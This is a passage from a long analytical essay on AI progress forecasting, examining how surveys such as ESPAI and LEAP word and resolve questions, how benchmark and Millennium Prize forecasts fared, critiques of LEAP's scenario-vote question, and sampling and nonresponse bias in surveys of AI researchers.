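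The whole list is worth scoring again. In 2016 researchers expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years, a deadline that passed in mid-2026. A new scoring can now also include the respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, whose answers Levermore had to leave out.

### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, when survey organisers began using the other six as a test of AI.

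ESPAI added its version in 2023. The machine gets a list of long-standing unsolved problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and has to solve one without further human input. VentureBeat reported that the combined forecast gave this an even chance within 27 years, or by 2050. That was three years after the date for HLMI. In the 2024 round the date was about 2054, according to Todd, even though the HLMI date had moved earlier.

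LEAP asked its panel in 2025 for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report a median of 60% by 2040, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. For 2030, the median was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety advocate quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that a week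 earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. But whether the event in the surveys has happened depends on how they word it. The forecasting site Metaculus (2024) has a third version of the question, for which the median date from 17 forecasters was December 2035.

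| Question | What AI must do | When the problem counts as solved | Does the Riemann proof qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | Solve a problem from the list without more human input | Not stated, and a lab need only be *able* to do it within a year | Not by itself, because Alpöge steered the work |
| LEAP | Solve it or substantially assist | When the Clay Institute recognises the solution | Almost certainly on AI's role, but not yet on recognition |
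| Metaculus | Solve it "operating independently" | After publication in a peer-reviewed journal | No, on both counts |

ESPAI's wording requires the AI to work "without more input", so whether this result qualifies depends on who did what. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the collaboration took about six weeks. By Alpöge's account, which Zvi quotes, Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. Claude then developed the argument and "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge does not yet understand all of it. Claude therefore did much of the hardest mathematics, but a person chose the direction after the work had begun, which the clause rules out.

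The clause is hard to apply even in cleaner cases. When the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem unaided, The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* asked who had written the prompt and who had selected the output. ESPAI's wording covers the prompt, since someone has to give the system the list, but it doesn't settle whether a person may run the system a hundred times and pick the one good answer.

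ESPAI also requires only that the task be feasible, and the list can include open problems much less famous than the Millennium ones. AI has solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. If six weeks of guidance from one mathematician was enough for the Riemann hypothesis, a leading lab could very probably get a model to solve some problem on such a list within a year without guidance. On that reading, the task became feasible by late 2026, about 24 years before the midpoint of the 2023 forecast.

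LEAP's wording handles AI's role better. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that five specialists would have to agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely to exist without the AI. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted a separate proof of more than 900 pages without AI, but it has known problems. Even a finished version would show only that people could prove the theorem, not that they would have found Claude's argument.

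The delay comes from LEAP's definition of "solved", which depends on recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute recognises a solution only after at least two years have passed since its publication in a qualifying outlet and mathematicians generally accept it. A file on Alpöge's website may not count as such a publication. Even if it does, the institute could not recognise the proof before November 2028, so LEAP's question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no", although AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The superforecaster Dan Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and answered 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

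This affects how to read the median of 20% for 2030. Anyone who knew the rule was estimating the chance of a published solution by the end of 2028, while anyone who didn't was allowing two more years for the mathematics. The rule explains less of the wide split for 2040, because two years matter little over such a long period. That split probably reflects real disagreement about AI.

If the institute recognises an AI-assisted solution by 2040, an expert who gave 81% will get a Brier penalty of 0.04, and one who gave 30% will get 0.49. A single event can't show which expert has better judgement, since things with a 30% chance happen three times in ten.

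### Benchmarks and the length of tasks

Most of these arguments don't arise with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, because the result is a score. LEAP's benchmark forecasts reached their target dates quickly, and most have been too low.

In 2025, the median expert expected AI to reach 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, whose problems might take a doctoral student several days. According to Todd, AI reached 94% by September 2026. Fewer than a quarter of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

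In November and December 2025, panellists next forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

A reader's comment on the institute's post makes the jump look less dramatic. The test set had only 15 hard problems. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five (33%), only two of which no model had solved before. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the 14% forecast amounted to two correct answers. The forecast was still clearly too low, but it missed by only three problems.

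The third forecast is for METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI can complete with 80% success. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

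The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for an eight-hour task. Going from the May result to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. Even if task length doubled only once a year, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

### Comparing the groups

Todd ranked superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic about recent progress. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months".

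The ranking of the groups depends on which questions are included. It holds for FrontierMath, where the public expected only 50% by 2030 and experts expected 75%, but not for the time horizon. There, superforecasters gave slightly higher forecasts than experts for 2026 and expected AI to reach the eight-hour task in 2028, while experts expected 2030. Superforecasters and experts gave about the same forecast on the Millennium question for 2030. The evidence for the error that nearly all forecasters shared is stronger than the evidence for the order of the groups.

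Todd also gives 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025, while the institute gives 33%. On 15 problems, that would be eight correct answers instead of five, so Todd may be counting another system or a later test. Todd says AI reached the three-hour horizon in April, but METR published the result in May. Neither difference changes the conclusion that the forecasts were too low.

Todd is probably too harsh in calling one forecast, a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027, "woefully off". It was woefully off about the mathematics, but if it was an answer to LEAP's question, it will score very well because of the two-year rule.

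Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. But superforecasters underestimated company revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The 2016 forecasts had the pace of progress about right until early 2023, but the 2025 forecasts were soon too low. Todd thinks this is because progress sped up after 2024 and forecasters, including Todd, expected it to fall partway back to the old trend. The choice of questions probably matters too, because labs compete to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, while ESPAI's list includes many tasks, like Angry Birds, that no lab is rushing to complete.

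### What a narrow question can't tell

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the field lacks resolved forecasts, which narrow questions produce. It also notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A benchmark question for 2030 may therefore stop being informative long before then, once every good model scores nearly full marks.

A larger problem is that success on a narrow task may not predict success on other tasks. ESPAI respondents placed a famous open problem in mathematics after HLMI, which would mean that machines could do everything people do before they could solve it. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has shown a robot that can wire a house. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics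 and still struggle to plan a wedding. A model can learn from clear feedback on a proof because a computer can check each step, but no such check exists for a wedding plan.

The misses are also correlated. The forecasts for FrontierMath, the Putnam contest and the Millennium problems all depended on how quickly AI would learn mathematics, so their errors are closer to one large mistake than to three separate ones. They are good evidence that researchers misjudged AI's progress in mathematics, but much weaker evidence that 2042 is too late for HLMI, which also depends on robots, costs and whatever task turns out to be hardest.

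Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, AI overtook several of the LEAP panellists' benchmark forecasts, but this seems to have barely changed their view of its broader impact. Over the same period, experts' average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale whose highest level is 10.

Narrow tasks could still help in assessing HLMI forecasts. ESPAI respondents each gave dates for four tasks, and most also gave dates for HLMI. An analyst could identify the 2023 respondents who did best on tasks that have since come due and check whether their HLMI dates differ from everyone else's. Four tasks are too few to judge one person but enough to compare large groups. However, when AI moves faster than expected, people who habitually predict early dates score best. The test would be more convincing if it also included tasks that arrived late, such as folding laundry, because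 optimism alone can't explain getting both kinds right.

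## How to decide whether the forecast event has happened

Whether a forecast counts as correct depends partly on the rule for settling the question, such as the two-year wait in LEAP's question about Millennium Prize problems. Organisers can use a public record, appoint judges, ask the panel to vote when the date comes, or set no rule. A strict rule makes a forecast easier to score, but it often makes the question less like the one readers wanted answered.

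### Records, judges and votes

LEAP uses published data where it can. For example, its experts forecast the figure that Our World in Data will report for global private investment in AI. The median forecast for 2030 was $260 billion, up from $130 billion in 2024. Anyone will be able to look up the answer, but Murphy and colleagues warn that the series may miss much of what companies spend on their own research and data centres, so a forecaster could predict the figure correctly and still badly misjudge how much money goes into AI.

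Records also change after people make their forecasts. Respondents who forecast the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist saw a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of a study. A later version implied about 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the figure respondents saw, but only about four times the revised one.

A clear rule can also exclude an event that most people would count. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. The ruling follows the question's wording, but a reader who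 wanted to know whether governments would intervene might reasonably count the suspension.

Judges can deal with cases that the organisers didn't foresee. For LEAP's question on the FrontierMath benchmark, the institute uses scores reported by Epoch AI, the group that runs the test. If the problems change, or nobody publishes a score in the final year, the institute can ask at least three specialists from outside the panel to decide. But forecasters then have to guess how people they can't identify will decide.

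A later vote can settle questions for which there is no record. LEAP asked what share of its experts will consider hallucination, among other weaknesses, a serious limitation of AI in 2030. A vote suits this question because the forecast is about expert opinion. When organisers instead use a vote to establish a fact, forecasters also have to predict who the voters will be and how well they will judge it. LEAP began in 2025 as a three-year project, so someone will have to extend it or assemble a new panel to hold a vote in 2030.

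ESPAI's question about HLMI has no rule for deciding whether HLMI has arrived. That lets AI Impacts ask directly about the event people care about, but two respondents with different forecasts could look at the same machines in 2045 and both claim to have been right. Murphy and colleagues are considering rewarding such forecasts without waiting for an outcome, by comparing each person's answers with other participants' answers. Organisers could then pay people within weeks for careful answers about 2100. But if the whole panel makes the same mistake, the comparison may not reveal it.

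People can interpret a question differently even when it has a detailed rule. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in American schools from their analysis because respondents had read it in opposite ways.

### The LEAP scenario question

In its first wave, in summer 2025, LEAP asked about the general pace of AI progress, which no public statistic measures. Respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used matching scenarios in a later survey, and their summary gives these examples:

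| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Capable assistant | Effective collaborator | Surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks |
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or even days |
| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
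| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

Respondents were instructed to consider what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it. An ability counted only if the AI was about as reliable as a 2025 professional and cost no more than that person's pay for the same time.

LEAP then asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". In the first version of their report (November 2025), Murphy and colleagues presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. The launch post shortened this to the chance of a rapid scenario.

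Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, first objected that the report left out the qualification that a scenario only had to be the best match of three, not come true. One of the report's authors agreed to restore it. Bouchard's more serious objection was that respondents had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability. If an election forecaster predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70% or 90%, depending on how sure the forecaster is of the prediction.

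A second critic, titotal, took up the objection in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, arguing that the team had mixed up three questions. The main text gave the chance that progress would be rapid, a footnote described the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", and the survey asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid".

### Why a share of votes is not a probability

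Take two invented forecasters. Anna is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 77% will choose something else. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that every panelist will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that none will. The share each of them expects, on average, is

Anna: 1 × 23% = 23%

Ben: 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%.

Anna and Ben should both answer 23%, because LEAP scores such estimates by squared error. If Ben answers *s*, his expected penalty is 0.23(1 − *s*)² + 0.77*s*², which is smallest when *s* is 0.23. (With absolute error, his best answer would be 0%.) But they disagree about the chance that "rapid" will get the most votes. Anna puts it at zero, because the other 77% have only two scenarios to choose from, so at least one of those must get 38.5% or more. Ben puts it at 23%.

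To get from the share to the probability of rapid progress, a reader would need to know how reliable each respondent expects the panel to be. Let *p* be the chance that progress really is rapid, *a* the share who would choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share who would choose it if it isn't. Then

expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

The same answer of 23% is compatible with very different values of *p*:

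| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The first reports were right only for respondents who expected a unanimous and correct panel, or whose expected errors cancelled out. Near-unanimity seems unlikely, because people already disagree about what the scenarios mean. One of the report's authors told Bouchard that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, while Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

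Some respondents probably didn't answer the question as written. Its full text ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, with no reminder of the question at the end. titotal reports that David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later said he had misread it. If some respondents made the same mistake that appears in the report's text, the published average mixes probabilities with shares of votes.

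### The institute's defence and the correction

The institute asked about a vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct forecast of progress. A vote produces a number, and the institute can reward whoever predicted it best. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also argued that the method separates a person's own opinion from the panel's. A respondent who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what other experts will say.

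This second argument is weaker. Someone who answers 50% may expect an even chance of rapid progress and a panel that recognises it, or may expect panelists to choose almost at random, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. Karger's other reply was that the error hardly affects the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. That is fair to the report as a whole, and titotal agreed that the criticism didn't undermine the rest of the report. But the 23% was among the figures most likely to be quoted, because few of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general.

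The institute had corrected both the report and the launch post by 2 December 2025. The report now states that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario is closest. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show what each respondent had in mind.

LEAP could have met the need for a score and still asked for the probability directly. titotal suggests asking two questions, one about progress itself and one about the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice. The second question can be scored, and comparing the answers would show how far respondents trust the panel.

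LEAP worded a later question about a vote more clearly. In spring 2026 it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, assuming a majority does agree, a median date of 2050.

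The Forecasting Research Institute's headline date of 2050 is easy to misread because it assumes that the event will happen. An 80% chance that it ever happens, multiplied by a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, gives only a 40% chance by 2050. On the same assumption, the experts put the chance of it happening by 2065 at 75%. Drawing a straight line between the two dates puts the overall 50% point at about 2057. A vote in the 2090s would need almost entirely new voters.

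### Several achievements in one scenario

Murphy and colleagues describe the scenarios as "bundles of outcomes", but the outcomes in a bundle may not happen together. Suppose that by the end of 2030 AI does years of research in weeks, writes good but not prizewinning novels, and can barely unload a dishwasher. A panelist who cares most about science might choose "rapid", one who cares most about robots might choose "slow", and one who averages the three might choose "moderate". They could choose different scenarios even if they agreed on all the facts, because the survey gives no weights for the outcomes.

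Such a mixture is quite likely. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to hard problems, but by late 2026 it had already done better than that in mathematics. The scenario's robots may take much longer. In late 2025, Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032, although the slow scenario includes simpler robots that need occasional help.

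Asking for the best match has an advantage over asking whether a whole scenario will come true, because a scenario can be the best match even if some of its parts don't happen. Respondents asked about the whole scenario would have to guess how closely its parts are linked. If five parts each have a 60% chance, the chance of all five is about 8% if they are independent (0.6 to the power of 5) and 60% if they always occur together. Respondents choosing the best match still have to decide how to treat the parts that don't happen.

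Bouchard's original complaint was that the lowest scenario assumes considerable progress. With no option for stagnation, respondents might take "slow" as the least that could happen and raise their other forecasts. The report's author replied that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that adding more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that the choice of scenarios had no effect. The institute could test this by giving a random half of the panel a version in which the lowest scenario is stagnation.

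### Scenarios as conditions

Karger and colleagues used scenarios to find out why people disagree about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast American economic growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, then assuming that progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid.

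An ordinary forecast of growth mixes a belief about AI with a belief about what AI does to the economy. For average growth *G*, the two combine as

E(*G*) = Σ P(scenario) × E(*G* | scenario).

Suppose one economist gives rapid AI progress a 50% chance and expects 3% growth if it happens, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 7%. Both expect 2% otherwise, so each forecasts 2.5% overall. An ordinary survey would record agreement, but the conditional forecasts show that they disagree about how likely rapid progress is and how much it would raise growth.

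The actual answers had something of this pattern. The groups' median forecasts of annual growth for 2045–49 were much closer together overall than under rapid progress:

| Group | Overall | If AI progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

Participants also estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. For the "rapid" scenario, the average was 14.0% among economists and 12.6% among superforecasters. Unlike LEAP's 23%, these figures are probabilities, but they still depend on how the panel would judge.

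Karger and colleagues conclude from the spread of individual answers that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. This contradicts a common view among economists of AI that the dispute is mostly about whether such systems will arrive. The conclusion is safer for 2030 than for 2050, because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only up to 2030. Two people who accept the rapid scenario may still expect very different AI in 2045, and the analysis would count the resulting gap in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics.

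LEAP has since used its scenarios in the same way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress by 2030 is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Forecasts of life satisfaction hardly differed between scenarios, so respondents did not simply forecast better outcomes on every question when told to assume faster progress.

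The ten-year gap in life expectancy may not be an effect of AI. War or a deep recession would slow AI down, so someone asked to imagine rapid progress may also imagine a richer and more peaceful world, where people would live longer even without faster AI progress. At most one of the two scenarios will occur, so at most one of the forecasts can be scored, and the institute will first have to decide which scenario best describes 2030.

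## Who is asked and who replies

Forecasts depend on who is asked, just as the result of a LEAP vote to settle a question depends on who sits on the panel. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only summit for leaders in AI safety answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The question borrowed much of ESPAI's wording for FAOL, including "Think feasibility, not adoption". The median respondent gave AGI an even chance by 2033. The researchers surveyed by ESPAI 14 months earlier had put FAOL at 2098.

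Some of that 65-year gap comes from asking about 90% of jobs instead of all of them, and some from the practice in ESPAI of asking about the hardest jobs first. But the two surveys were also given to very different groups of people.

### Whom each survey can speak for

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people it is meant to reach. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, the frame was everyone who had published in 2022 at five large AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and were left with 18,459 after excluding those that bounced. If the people who replied resemble those who didn't, the results describe researchers who publish at those venues, but not engineers who build AI systems without publishing.

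The sampling frame gives every author the same weight, so a student with one co-authored paper counts as much as the professor who ran the project. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so many of the "2,778 experts" were not senior scientists.

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses LEAP's experts itself. It can therefore include economists, policy specialists and company staff whom a list of authors would miss, but the panel is not a random sample of any larger group. If 60% of panelists expect something, it doesn't follow that 60% of computer scientists do. The panel also loses members over time. It started with 339 experts, not counting superforecasters, and the institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters combined completed both the first and eighth waves. Because the institute compares the same people's answers across waves, departures can't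 create a false change of opinion, but they can make the remaining members less typical of the original panel.

The summit survey represents an even narrower group, the attendees who answered and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Someone who expects human-level AI in a hundred years has little reason to build a career on preventing its dangers, so people's forecasts affect whether they end up in the sample. One critic also objected that the organisers had picked guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, given them memos to read, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that many attendees had formed their opinions long before, and that attendees' own votes had soon decided which memos got attention. The survey is useful for learning what people who set priorities in AI safety believe, but it provides little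 evidence about the views of AI researchers in general.

A public event at Harvard shows a similar effect with a question taken from ESPAI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the event, the audience gave a median chance of 40–60% that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% in the 2023 ESPAI. The Harvard question added a word in brackets, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and was asked more than two years later, all of which may have raised the answers. But the most likely main cause seems to be that people who attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most to begin with.

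### Response rates

Most people who receive a long survey by email ignore it. The table lists the response rates for the large surveys of AI researchers, including one by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) that was mainly about attitudes. The numbers of invitations are approximate and are calculated from the published response rates.

| Survey | Invitations | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
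| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 that arrived | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052, of which 1,580 kept | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | Roughly 100,000 | About 4,250 | 4% |

These response rates are low but not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts points out that O'Donovan and colleagues got a much lower rate and apparently excluded 20% of their completed surveys. AI Impacts is comparing a rival survey with its own, but the difference in rates is clear.

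ESPAI's response rate has fallen in each round since 2022. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, the organisers discarded 472 replies, nearly a quarter of the total, because they had invited those people by mistake. If about a quarter of all invitations went to the wrong people, the response rate among the intended recipients was still about 10%.

A survey's response rate can overstate how many people gave forecasts, because some respondents skip the forecasting questions. Zhang and colleagues got the highest rate in the table, but 214 of their 524 respondents didn't answer the forecasting questions, and they excluded a few more for unusable answers. Their forecasts come from 296 people, or 11% of those invited. In the 2023 ESPAI, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so that survey probably lost fewer forecasts this way, despite its lower response rate.

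### When a low rate causes bias

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who reply hold different views from people who don't. Let *r* be the response rate, *R* the average answer among those who reply, and *N* the average that the others would have given. The average for everyone is *rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*, so a survey that reports *R* is wrong by

*R* − [*rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*] = (1 − *r*)(*R* − *N*).

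As a hypothetical example, suppose 50% of respondents expect HLMI by 2045 but only 40% of nonrespondents do. The survey would overstate the true share by 8.5 percentage points with a 15% response rate, and by 4 points with a 60% rate. If both groups held the same view, there would be no error whatever the response rate.

A low response rate therefore magnifies any difference in views between people who reply and people who don't, but it doesn't create one. Some people don't reply for reasons that have little to do with their views on AI, such as a spam filter or a paper deadline, while others don't reply because they think questions about human-level AI are silly. Raising the rate can even make the bias worse, if the organisers' extra efforts mostly attract enthusiasts. A larger sample wouldn't remove the bias either. With 2,778 replies the margin of random error is already small, and a survey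 of 20,000 people with the same tendency to attract enthusiasts would be just as biased.

### ESPAI's safeguards

AI Impacts tried to attract people who had no special interest in the subject. Before the main 2023 mailing, it offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. Those offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered $50 to everyone, including the group first offered nothing. The survey takes about 16 minutes, so $50 gives an indifferent researcher a reason to reply, though it is probably less persuasive to someone on a technology company's salary.

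The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it included the organisers' names and links to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have found out more. In 2022 AI Impacts tried different logos and affiliations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, well known for its warnings about AI. The logos made no clear difference, although the team was also changing other parts of the email and didn't run a careful experiment. Repeated reminders mattered more, raising the 2022 response rate from 8–9% after the early emails to about 17%.

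Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who replied in 2023 with 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, academics and less-cited researchers were also more likely to reply.

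Differences like these bias the forecasts only if the groups also disagree. Respondents' citation counts had no significant effect on the HLMI dates they predicted, although the test covered only about 230 people and could have missed a moderate effect. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. The clearest correction is for Asia. Respondents who took their first degree there made up 39% of those in the regional comparison and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. If this group responded at 84% of the normal rate, its true share would be about 46%. Correcting for this would move the combined date less than a year earlier (7% of 11 years).

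### Do worried researchers reply more often?

Critics of ESPAI most often argue that it overestimates the risk of catastrophe because people who fear AI are more likely to respond. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers probably do respond more often. A few of them wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations.

This group has little effect on the median. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If such people reply at twice the rate of everyone else, their true share is about 5%, so the survey overrepresents them by about five percentage points. AI Impacts also calculated the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment using only respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", and it was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

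Unworried researchers could also have skewed the results by leaving when they saw the questions. In 2023, however, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, and that share would fall only to 49% even if all 492 would have given less. The evidence against this bias is weaker for the 2022 round, in which only 73% of respondents finished.

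These checks leave out the researchers who never opened the survey, who are by far the largest group. Someone can have thought little about AI risk because they consider it nonsense, and such a person may also be the least inclined to answer questions about "the future of AI progress". Removing the enthusiasts from the sample doesn't bring the scoffers back. With a 15% response rate, the median for all researchers drops below 5% if the share of non-respondents who would give at least 5%, *x*, satisfies

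0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × *x* < 50%,

which means *x* below about 49%. Non-respondents would need to be only nine percentage points less likely than respondents to give such an answer. AI Impacts calls it "highly implausible" that strongly motivated researchers produce the 5% median, and it is right about that group. A mild and general reluctance among the unworried would be enough, however, and nobody has ruled it out.

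The limited evidence is mixed. Among respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their field, 48% gave a chance of at least 5%, compared with 58% overall, but 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations did. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a quick way to explain why. Of the 12 who did, two objected to the effects of such research, including the attention it draws to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve answers from almost 20,000 invitations are too few to show how common that motive is.

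In one table in Grace and colleagues' appendix, 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Another table gives a median of 5% for what appears to be the same group and question. The two figures can't both be right, because a median of 5% means that at least half gave 5% or less. The recalculation for people who had thought little used the separate extinction questions, so the conflict doesn't directly affect it.

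The finding that many researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more is much more reliable than the exact median. If non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give at least 5%, about a third of all researchers would still do so, far too many to dismiss as a fringe. Portfolio reports that only 3% of respondents to the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their main worry. That doesn't contradict the finding, because a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and worry more about disinformation.

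AI Impacts has suggested a better test for nonresponse bias: offering a random group much more than $50 to reply. If 40% of the group replied instead of 10% and gave the same answers, the bias would look small. If their estimates of risk were clearly lower, that would support the critics.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the forecast dates too early. Part of this selection happens before anyone is invited, because people who expect AI to disappoint are less likely to go into the field. Payments and reminders can't correct for this, because those sceptics were never in the sampling frame.

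### Groups that give different dates

In every ESPAI round from 2016 to 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Zhang and colleagues found the same in 2019, with timelines 49% shorter in a model that used only personal characteristics. When they added features of the survey to the model, only the question format had a significant effect. In 2023, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10% in the Asian-educated group and 5% in the North American one, so the Asian-educated respondents aren't simply more optimistic about AI.

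Nobody has established why the groups differ, but the make-up of the field can change the combined HLMI date. If the share of researchers educated in Asia rose by ten percentage points, that date would come about a year earlier, even if nobody changed their mind. This effect may partly explain why the small group that Zhang and colleagues recontacted from the 2016 survey gave later dates than the full sample. Only 14% of those who replied had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply.

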